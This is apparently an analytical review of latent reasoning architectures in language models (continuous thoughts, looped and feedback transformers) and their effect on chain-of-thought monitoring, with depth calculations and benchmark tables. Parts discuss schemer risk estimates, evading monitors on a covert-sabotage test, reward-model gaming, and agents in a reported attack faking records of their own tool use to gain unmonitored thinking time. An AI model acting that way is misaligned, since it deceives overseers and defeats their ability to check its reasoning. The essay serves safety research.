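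How far a model would drift probably depends on the design. Coconut and CODI learn their thoughts from written solutions, so they keep some connection to human reasoning. That connection would be weaker in a model that learned long latent chains through reinforcement learning, with no written examples. According to the essay, some protection should remain even without readable reasoning, because the same weights produce a model's short answers and its long thoughts, and a model with a benign character in one is likely to have it in the other. No published experiment seems to compare how often the same training produces misaligned aims in written and latent reasoners, so this half of the argument is still mostly theoretical.

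The two effects multiply. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of being a schemer, as in the essay, and oversight misses 40% of schemers. The chance of an undetected schemer is

0.15 × 0.40 = 6%.

If latent reasoning raised the share missed to 80%, the risk would be 12%. If it also raised the chance of scheming to 20%, the risk would be 16%. All of these numbers except the 15% are illustrative, but whatever the numbers, harder detection alone cannot raise the risk above the chance that the model is misaligned.

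### Defining opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, to compare precisely how much different models can think without writing. Counting layers isn't precise enough, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer.

A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates, which here take at most two numbers each. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers in pairs, for example, has a depth of three. For a network that computes a function f,

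depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit.

The definition uses the smallest possible depth, so an inefficient program doesn't make a network look deeper than it is. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise an enormous lookup table could replace any calculation. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

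Whoever makes the measurement then marks some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the prompt and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width of the vectors, and T is the number of tokens.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
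| Network with recurrent layers instead of attention | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thoughts | L × number of thoughts × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of vectors | No limit from L, T or D |

Lasting memory has no such limit because each new memory can build on the unseen reasoning stored in earlier ones.

The definition doesn't specify which points count as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues add a rule for this and call their version NLS depth. Under their rule, a point counts as interpretable if the model first learned what to output there by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images. The point no longer counts if developers later add other kinds of output, such as vectors, mixtures of tokens or invented symbols, or alter the model so that it uses ordinary tokens to encode something else, such as its own internal vectors. A developer can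 check all this from the design and the training plan before training begins.

### From 5,160 steps to 5 million

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number and context is the length of the text in tokens. Almost all the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs. Each layer has four sums that depend on the width, two in the attention block and two in the feed-forward block. Attention also adds up values across the whole context. Of the remaining 17 steps, seven come from comparing queries with keys of 128 numbers each, two from the extra width inside the feed-forward block, and eight from smaller operations.

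Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, the depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the context would add only 60 steps, and doubling the width 240. Adding loops or continuous thoughts multiplies the whole figure:

| Version of the model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| One pass per token | 5,160 |
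| Two loops per token | 10,320 |
| Four loops per token | 20,640 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 5,160,000 |

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The version with two loops is well within the range of existing models. As *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out, a model with 32 layers looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than one with 64 layers that runs once. But four continuous thoughts would take the example past 17,000, and a thousand would take it to about 300 times that depth.

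Ordinary scaling increases depth much more slowly. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. At recent rates of growth in training compute, depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Adding a second loop therefore increases depth as much as three or four years of ordinary scaling, and 1,000 continuous thoughts would increase it as much as about 34 years of scaling.

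The two versions of the measure aren't interchangeable. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can combine several small operations. Redwood's detailed count for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, while the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives 4,490. That paper's figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B therefore shouldn't be compared with the 17,000 ceiling.

### What the measure misses

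Depth limits how long a chain of hidden reasoning can be, but a model may use much shorter chains than its depth allows, as the full-bandwidth transformer seems to have done. Depth also doesn't indicate whether a model would use hidden reasoning for anything harmful.

A low NLS depth can also be misleading. If reinforcement learning turned a chain of thought into gibberish, NLS depth would stay the same, because the tokens would still have started out as human language. Sheffield and colleagues defined it this way so that it wouldn't depend on how training turned out. It would also stay the same if a model learned to do more of its reasoning within one pass, even though less of that reasoning would appear in the text.

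Some architectures look deeper than they are. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers runs two long normalisation routines, and each routine adds about 100 steps. Together they contribute

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 steps.

Each routine works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out dangerous reasoning. Redwood Research regards the high figure as a flaw in the definition. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is less clear-cut. It replaces some ordinary attention with a form that carries a state from token to token, which adds depth. Redwood considers this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

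For looped models, multiplying by the number of loops gives the maximum length of a hidden chain only if early loops can't read what later loops stored for previous tokens. Huginn's shared cache lets them read it, so a hidden chain could grow with every token even though the number of loops per token stayed fixed.

Measuring depth can also miss communication between agents. If many deeply recurrent agents switched from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, their combined depth might hardly change, because each agent could already think in long hidden chains, but the amount of computation outside readable text would increase enormously. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation within any group of models that share information without readable text. In a separate proposal, it calls depth an incomplete proxy for this kind of communication.

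The measure also counts some forms of continual learning but not others. An agent that reads one stored vector a week and writes another adds to its opaque serial depth, though Redwood considers such slow loops less worrying than fast ones. Test-time training of the kind Tandon and colleagues developed also counts, because the weight changes are part of how the model processes a text. But weight updates between sessions count as ordinary training and add nothing, even though people can't read the new weights either. A model could therefore change a great deal over a year of nightly updates while its opaque serial depth stayed the same.

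## The case that the added risk is small

Several independent arguments suggest that latent reasoning would add little risk. Written reasoning may already reveal less than overseers assume, or it may soon stop being useful, whatever architecture developers choose. The loops in current designs may add too little hidden reasoning to matter. Latent reasoning might even allow safer training.

### What written reasoning already leaves out

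If a chain of thought omits much of what a model computes, replacing it with vectors loses less information about the model's reasoning than it seems to. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it matches the computation behind the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra forward passes that writing provides, even though the words don't reflect what it computes during those passes. Or it may hide information in its choice of words (steganography).

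*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models followed the hint to a wrong answer 10,506 times. In 11.8% of those cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer contained any word related to the hint. Matching words is a crude test because it can miss a paraphrased hint or count a word like "pattern" that the model used for some other reason.

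The same experiment also gives a reason to keep written reasoning, because an overseer who could read only the final answers would have missed most of the evidence. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases, and the answers in 32.8%. With one model, GPT-OSS-120B, 93.0% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but none of the 819 answers did.

Omissions might be harmless if they occurred only when a model had no need to write. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that they also occur when it does. They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid disease from patient records, and looked at cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% without a chain of thought. They then removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the diagnosis again. If the model is correct with probability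 p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is missing, the fact must have influenced at least

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

of the correct answers. If removing a fact lowered the success rate from 50% to 40%, for example, the minimum would be 20%. The actual minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry about the hormone thyroxine. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

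These facts seem to have influenced the reasoning before the model settled on a diagnosis. When the researchers kept the earlier reasoning fixed and inserted a fact just after the model settled on a diagnosis, the patient's sex had only about 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine entry about 14%.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is the best reply to the sceptics. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues took several steps to decipher, such as a sum hidden in a record of code changes. In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the clue without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

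METR also had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. That error rate would be a problem where misconduct is rare, because if one run in 1,000 involved cheating, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every cheating run it caught. The prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

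The two experiments are compatible because deciphering a clue took its own line of reasoning, while the patient's sex could influence a diagnosis without one. Bürger and colleagues expect a chain of thought to be reliable when the behaviour requires enough consecutive passes devoted to it, provided training hasn't taught the model to hide its reasoning. They didn't test this, and their models had at most 31 billion parameters.

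On this account, the sceptics are right about biases and quick decisions. A model that slightly favours its developer's products, for example, might leave no sign of this in its text. But latent reasoning would remove the written record of long plans, where that record is most useful. Bürger and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how many dangerous behaviours need that much dedicated reasoning.

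A chain of thought that omits some of the model's reasoning is also less serious than one that misstates it, because a monitor can still use an incomplete record. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that incompleteness explains part of what faithfulness tests count as unfaithfulness.

### A safeguard that may not last

Even researchers who value chain-of-thought monitoring call it fragile. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) names four threats to it: drift away from legible English, training that directly optimises the reasoning, indirect effects of other training, and latent reasoning. Avoiding latent reasoning would leave the other three. Sceptics conclude that researchers should focus on longer-lasting safeguards.

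The evidence of decline became much stronger during 2026. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low chain-of-thought controllability, meaning models had little ability to reshape their reasoning when instructed to.

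By September, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI was reporting substantially higher controllability for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessors. Anthropic reported a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon over an earlier Gemini model after accounting for reasoning length.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, and it points to causes beyond architecture. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, though the paper calls these measures imperfect proxies. This strongly supports the sceptics' forecast, especially because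 OpenAI relies on such monitoring.

According to *What is neuralese?*, some people at OpenAI answered criticism of Astra by arguing that chain-of-thought monitoring was never a long-term solution, and that researchers should work on reading models' thoughts directly. That argument doesn't settle what to do before a replacement is ready. In the essay's analogy, an employer filling a high-stakes job wouldn't stop interviewing candidates just because brain scans might one day reveal their intentions.

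Monitoring is also useful now. In almost every setting that OpenAI tested in 2025, reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its monitor would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face attack if it had been running. Even if monitoring works for only two more years, it could prevent an incident in that time.

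Developers may be able to slow the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models can be trained to be easier to monitor, even after their monitorability has degraded. It is unclear how well these gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Developers could also accept what OpenAI calls a monitorability tax by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model can come close to the abilities of a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

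These remedies work only if the relevant information is in the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes missing information as the most urgent kind of failure, because even a better monitor can't recover information that was never written down. Latent reasoning would make that failure more common, so the fragility of written reasoning is also a reason to avoid damaging it further.

Two people could agree on the facts about how fast monitorability will fall and how much of it training can restore, and still disagree about whether a company should accept slower or more expensive models to keep a partial safeguard for a few more years. To inform that choice, Davies and Bearman suggest that developers regularly compare a monitor that sees only actions with one that also reads the reasoning, and reconsider the priority of preserving readable reasoning if the difference between them shrinks.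 The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief treats monitoring as one layer among several, so developers can work on other safeguards without giving up monitoring.

### How much a few loops add

Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that more than two passes barely helped and made training much slower. Looping moves computation into vectors that people can't read, but Raschka points out that using a larger ordinary model has the same effect.

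This argument is hard to fault when the two models have the same depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts the argument and guesses that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights in every loop limits what the model can express.

But the comparison doesn't account for how easily a developer can add depth later. Making an ordinary model deeper makes its training slower and more expensive, and its depth is fixed after that. A looped model might be able to run more loops after training with little or no extra work. Huginn, for example, could effectively use 64 loops, about twice its training average. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the essay, compares the loop count to a dial that a company could set low today and turn up tomorrow. OpenAI's assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor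 of two of GPT-4's applies only to the number of loops Astra runs now.

Adding more loops may not be worthwhile. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, published looped models have tended to use fewer loops as they have grown. Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. In one experiment with a very small model, performance fell somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether large models behave similarly, but if they do, computing costs and instability would keep loop counts low even without a safety commitment.

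Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth is dangerous. The essay quotes safety researcher Fabien Roger, who counts a model as relying mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable words. By Roger's count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so it could loop 250 times between words and still meet that standard. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reports that experts on circuit complexity see little value in a limit on depth unless it is very low.

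By an informal estimate cited in the essay, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Loops would probably add less than new layers do, so a second loop should have little effect. But agents can reduce how much hidden reasoning they need. In the Hugging Face attack, agents faked records of their own tool use. An agent that can do this can use the faked records to gain unmonitored time to think, so it doesn't have to plan a whole deception in one pass.

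The disagreement about loops is therefore mostly factual, and depends on how many loops remain useful in a large model and how much hidden reasoning an agent needs to escape oversight. Until these are known, the choice is between allowing extra loops by default and first requiring evidence that they don't weaken monitoring.

### Training on good answers instead of rewards

Some advocates argue that latent reasoning could make models better aligned. Developers can grade a program exactly by running tests, but they can't grade a joke that way. For tasks like writing jokes, they usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human ratings, then use reinforcement learning to raise the main model's score. The main model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, sometimes in ways developers struggle to notice.

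Training on examples of good answers avoids this problem, because it only adjusts the weights to make each good answer more probable, so nothing has to grade the model's own attempts. This training is harder when the model reasons before it answers. People rarely write down how they came up with a joke, so the examples don't include the reasoning. Training also can't trace an error in the answer back through reasoning in words.

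Continuous thoughts remove that second obstacle. If x is the question, y a known good answer and h₁ to hₙ the model's thoughts, training can minimise

−log P(y given x, h₁, …, hₙ)

by tracing the error back through every thought. Coconut already learns this way in its final stage. Advocates conclude that developers could teach a model to reason about tasks that are hard to grade without giving it a reward model to fool. They accept that agents would still need reinforcement learning for their actions.

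Critics have corrected one step in this argument. Developers can also train written reasoning on known good answers, even though they can't trace errors directly through the words. Let z be a chain of thought that the model might write. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇P(y given x) = E[ P(y given x, z) × ∇log P(z given x) + ∇P(y given x, z) ],

where E is an average over chains that the model samples. Suppose one chain gives the good answer a probability of 60% and another gives it 20%. The first term reinforces the first chain three times as strongly, and the second term makes the good answer more probable after either chain. This is a form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient, but the reward is the probability of a known answer, so there is still no reward model to fool.

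The remaining difference is efficiency. The estimate from sampled chains is noisy, and advocates expect latent training to learn from fewer examples. Critics reply that tracing errors directly saves computation but may not reduce the number of examples. Training through a long series of thoughts is also difficult because the error signal can fade or grow out of control as it passes back through them.

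Both methods work badly when a question has very many good answers. If the task is to invent a story, each training example contains just one of countless possible stories. When a model develops a single good idea, the example almost always contains a different one, so the model gets little credit for its reasoning.

A more basic objection is that making a model easier to train doesn't necessarily give it better aims. Models that reason in text and models that reason in latent space can learn from the same good answers, so any safety benefit would have to come from a difference in how the two methods shape the model, and advocates have offered no evidence of such a benefit. *Ulterior Motives* also found that latent reasoners can give good answers without good reasoning. A company that wanted a capable agent would probably add reinforcement learning afterwards, which would bring back the incentive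 to game rewards, in a model whose reasoning nobody could read.

Researchers could settle much of this by training written and latent reasoners on the same good answers, then comparing how often each cheats on new tasks. In the meantime, developers could train written reasoners with rewards based on known answers, which would remove the reward model and keep the reasoning readable.

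## Whether latent reasoning outperforms written reasoning

Developers would have little reason to give up readable reasoning unless latent reasoning made their models more capable or cheaper to run. The best evidence so far that it does comes from models that add some latent computation but still write out their reasoning. There is much less evidence that latent vectors can replace written reasoning.

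### Coconut's early results

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Coconut was about as accurate as a model that wrote out its reasoning, and it used about a tenth as many tokens. On ProsQA, a harder set, Coconut scored 97%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning.

Aswal and colleagues later trained similar models and also tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

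| Model | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 79.0% | 41.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 35.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 41.8% |
| Filler tokens instead of thoughts | 95.4% | 26.4% |

Even the filler model beat written reasoning on ProsQA by 16 points, so continuous thoughts can't explain most of Coconut's lead on that test. On GSM8K, Coconut beat the filler model by nine points but did worse than written reasoning. CODI matched written reasoning with only six thoughts, which meaningfully shortened the reasoning, though the model was very weak.

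### Latent reasoning instead of text

*Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the year's strongest results for latent reasoning. Its method lets a model vary how many continuous thoughts it produces before answering. On a version of GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.1% with this method, using an average of 3.4 thoughts. The same model scored 36.1% with Coconut and 19.2% with a written chain of thought averaging 121 tokens.

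That written baseline looks far too weak, since GPT-2, a model about 65 times smaller, scored 41.9% with written reasoning in the experiment by Aswal and colleagues. The result is good evidence that Latent Thought Flow improves on earlier latent methods, but poor evidence that it outperforms written reasoning.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.3% when it used a single thought. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter transformer trained by Wang and colleagues scored 46.4% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, by writing out its solutions. The two models were trained differently, and one thought is a severe limit, but the gap suggests that a very short latent chain can't yet replace a long written solution.

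A model can also reason in vectors first and then in text. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to take a fixed number of latent steps, from 5 to 100, and then write the rest of the solution. These models often reached correct answers in fewer total steps than models trained on the same written solutions, and they were more accurate when the length limit was tight.

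### Latent feedback alongside text

The full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary text at every step, so researchers can switch its feedback off and see what changes. Wang and colleagues did this with 1-billion-parameter models. The first row of the table counts training compute as tokens multiplied by the average number of passes over them.

| | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, more data | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
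|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 400 billion | 1 trillion | 600 billion | 600 billion |
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 42.3% |

Turning on the feedback raised the same model's score by two to five points on every test. On three of the four tests, the model with feedback also did better than the ordinary model trained on more data, and it used 40% less training compute. For the feedback scores, the model made a second pass over each question, which adds some computation before it starts writing.

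*Attention Latent Feedback* reports a similar gain at a somewhat larger scale. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, while the computation for each written token rose by about 1.1%. In two smaller models, feedback from a layer slightly below the top worked better than feedback from the top layer itself, possibly because the top layer specialises in predicting the next word, which the model receives as input anyway.

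But a developer could use the extra training compute for a bigger ordinary model instead. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using models of 60 to 778 million parameters. Feedback increased training compute per token by 20 to 27%. According to a formula fitted to the results, it improved the model's predictions only as much as increasing its parameter count by 10 to 19% would. At equal training compute, a larger ordinary transformer would therefore do slightly better.

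Feedback looks better when the model's size is fixed, for example because it has to run on a laptop. The developer's alternative is then to train an ordinary model for longer on the same text. Huang and colleagues compared the two with enough compute for the ordinary model to go through its data about twice. To predict text equally well, feedback needed 8% more compute with 12.5 distinct tokens of text per parameter, but 44% to 48% less with 400 tokens per parameter.

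A small model with plenty of data runs out of capacity, so it benefits from feedback, which works like a modest increase in capacity. When data is scarce, another pass through the data helps more than feedback. Most current models have enough data per parameter to benefit more from feedback, since the median ordinary model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter.

Looped models have reached larger sizes. In November 2026, the company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. It runs 12 of its 24 layers three times. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solved 48.2% of the software tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, the best score for an open model under 100 billion parameters. It also reports that looping helps the model reach answers with fewer tokens.

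Outside testing supports the claim of efficiency but not the claim about tokens. Artificial Analysis found in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that the model matched Qwen3.8 27B on a broad index of tests with about 2.8 times less compute. However, it wrote about 38% more tokens, averaging 152,000 per task, so it has clearly not replaced written reasoning. The two models also differ in data, training and other aspects of design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loops.

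### Why latent reasoning is hard to train

Feedback breaks the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. According to *Feedback Shortcut* (2026), exact training on a text of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 passes in sequence instead of one. Chips that rely on parallel calculation for their speed would be underused during most of those passes.

The full-bandwidth transformer's parallel approximation is much cheaper. With its typical mix of one-, two- and three-pass batches, the average is

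0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes,

so training takes about 28% more computation. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) notes that methods of this kind trade training cost against the quality of the approximation. It describes the step-by-step training of Coconut and its successors as difficult to scale. Developers may not have to start from scratch, though. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) presents a form of feedback that they can add to an existing model with a few billion tokens of further training.

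Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Training often reuses solutions that an earlier version of the model wrote, which requires calculating each token's probability under the current version. An ordinary transformer can calculate all these probabilities in one pass. With feedback, the probability of token t depends on the vector hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start. Wang and colleagues suggest either saving the old model's vectors, which would introduce some bias, or again using a few parallel passes, but they have not tested either method. This gap is important because developers train models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning.

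Feedback also interferes with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. The software drafts several tokens with little compute, then the full model checks them all at once. A model with feedback can't check the third drafted token until it has computed the top-layer vector for the second. *Feedback Shortcut* trains substitute vectors for the model to use while it checks the draft, then corrects them in later passes.

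Another obstacle is that latent reasoning has no human examples to imitate. Ordinary training text contains proofs, worked exercises and arguments, so a model picks up a good deal of written reasoning before anyone trains it to reason. No such collection of useful thought vectors exists. Coconut, CODI and the method of Kumar and colleagues therefore learn from written solutions. In the last of these, a small added network predicts how to move from the vector for one word of a solution to the vector for the next:

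target step = e(next word) − e(current word).

Training penalises errors less at later positions, so the latent path can gradually depart from the written one. This gives the model a sensible starting point, but mostly teaches it shorter versions of reasoning that people or models have already written out. The full-bandwidth transformer does not need worked solutions, because it learns to use feedback while predicting ordinary text.

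Most continuous thoughts also lack the variety that comes from sampling words. A model that reasons in words can produce ten different solutions to a problem, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever the successful ones have in common. Coconut's thoughts are the same every time it sees the same question. In one common method, the training signal for attempt i is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

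Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) ÷ n.

If every attempt contains the same thoughts and ends in the same answer, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing.

Latent Thought Flow adds randomness to the thoughts themselves. For each one, the model calculates an average vector μ and a spread σ, and the software draws

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε,

where ε is random noise. Training then tries to make the probability of each chain of thoughts proportional to

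R = V × e^(−λT),

where V measures the quality of the answer, T is the number of thoughts and λ sets the cost of each thought. If λ were 0.5, for example, a chain of two thoughts should come up about 2.7 times as often as an equally good chain of four. This keeps several good chains in use instead of pushing the model towards a single best one. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 59.7% on three tests. A standard reinforcement learning method averaged 47.5% and used over six times as many thoughts. Full-bandwidth models keep their variety more simply, by continuing to sample a word at every step.

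Finally, training may seldom move a model away from written reasoning because written reasoning works well enough. A model that has already learned to reason in words gets useful results that way, while its first attempts to reason in vectors are likely to be poor. Training by small improvements would then keep refining the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues worried about a version of this problem and designed their feedback so that the model couldn't easily ignore the vector. However, a small experiment with a simpler design showed no sign that the model would ignore the vector.

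Wang and colleagues found more support for the idea later in training. Before instruction tuning, the full-bandwidth model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, which may mean that some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors. The effect was weaker after tuning on solutions that ordinary models had written. Wang and colleagues suspect that imitating those solutions taught the model to write out every step again. Training it on its own solutions might prevent this, but they have not tried it.

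### What loops and written steps can compute

The theoretical case for extra depth is stronger than the experimental one. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses two problems that require several steps of reasoning. One is recognising a regular language, which means reading a sequence while tracking which of a fixed number of states applies, much like following a ball under one of several cups as they are shuffled. The other is graph connectivity, which asks whether a chain of links joins two points. If standard conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length.

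A looped transformer can solve both if the number of loops grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. To track the cups, it can work out the combined effect of the first and second swaps, of the third and fourth, and so on, in parallel, then combine those results in pairs. After k rounds, each result covers 2ᵏ swaps, so a thousand swaps take about ten rounds and a million about twenty.

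An ordinary transformer with enough layers can do the same for inputs up to a certain length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols and graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Current large models may therefore need few loops or none for problems like these.

Written reasoning can also solve these problems, but the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n. Loops therefore need fewer sequential steps, but that doesn't mean vectors can solve problems that a long enough text can't. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. In the researchers' experiments with regular languages, though, the depth that models needed to learn the task closely matched the theory.

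This theory supports loops more than it supports feedback, because feedback gives the full-bandwidth transformer no extra serial depth while it writes. The model can gain depth while reading by running the question through the network several times. With two such feedback passes, a model trained on 100 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 400 billion. *The Temporal Residual* found that a model with feedback can also gain depth from meaningless filler tokens, because each one adds serial computation, whereas fillers can't take an ordinary transformer beyond its normal depth.

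### Whether continuous thoughts drive the answer

A model can produce thoughts and then answer correctly without using them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* by editing the rules in ProsQA puzzles so that the other of the two possible answers became correct. They then counted how often each model switched to the new correct answer on puzzles it had originally solved.

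| Model | Answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| No reasoning | 0.3% |

Coconut had the highest accuracy on the original puzzles, so it had probably learned a shortcut that worked on them without following the rules. As training replaced the second and third written steps with thoughts, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of answers that followed the edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The share of answers that followed the edits fell less when the researchers directly trained each thought to reflect the step it had replaced.

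Jin and colleagues also trained Coconut on two versions of GSM8K, one with a choice of two answers and one that required the model to produce the number. Coconut beat written reasoning only on the two-choice version, where its answers came to depend less on its latent thoughts, since replacing them with noise changed fewer answers as training went on. On the open-ended version, noise changed more answers as training went on, but Coconut did worse than written reasoning.

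Together with the finding by Aswal and colleagues that Coconut solves ProsQA almost as well with its thoughts removed, this is strong evidence against the claim that Coconut searches for solutions to the puzzles in its continuous thoughts. This evidence doesn't prove that the thoughts have no effect, because a network can have several ways to reach an answer, and Aswal and colleagues could still change Coconut's answers by greatly amplifying particular directions in its thoughts. One variant of Coconut, which sometimes trained on examples from other stages, even improved from 30.8% to 39.1% on GSM8K when the researchers removed its thoughts.

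Other designs give better evidence that latent steps can be useful. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) studied a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and found that its latent steps performed computation specific to each problem and important to the answer. But this was far from the extended hidden reasoning that supporters hope for and critics fear, because most of the computation took place in a single transition, as the model entered its latent mode.

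Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn, the looped model, performed better with more loops, especially in mathematics and code. However, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found little sign that the loops carry out separate steps of reasoning.

### Scaling to frontier models

The controlled experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model in the tests of Latent Thought Flow had 8 billion parameters, and the largest in *Attention Latent Feedback* had 4 billion. Wang and colleagues used more training text than earlier work on feedback, but their models had only 1 billion parameters.

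The best basis for a forecast is the formula that Huang and colleagues fitted to models of up to 271 million parameters. It predicted the results for a model about three times larger to within 0.3%. It also predicts that, when models of the same size are compared, feedback will save more compute the larger the models are. A frontier model would be hundreds of times larger than anything they tested, so the forecast could easily be wrong.

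Even if the formula holds, feedback would not become much more attractive to a developer who is free to build a bigger model. At 100 tokens per parameter, it is worth 1.14 times as many parameters in a model with 100 million. In a model with 100 billion, which is 1,000 times larger, the formula gives

1.14 × 1,000^0.007 ≈ 1.20.

That is about the same as the lowest extra training cost in the experiments, so the two options would be roughly equal.

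The evidence on loops at large scale is harder to interpret. Raschka reports that two passes worked best for Nanbeige, but Nanbeige is a small model. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses loops at the frontier, but Astra's scores can't be used to measure how much the loops contribute without an ordinary version trained in the same way. No published experiment seems to have put large models with and without latent recurrence through the same long reinforcement learning, which would give a model the best chance of learning to use long latent chains.

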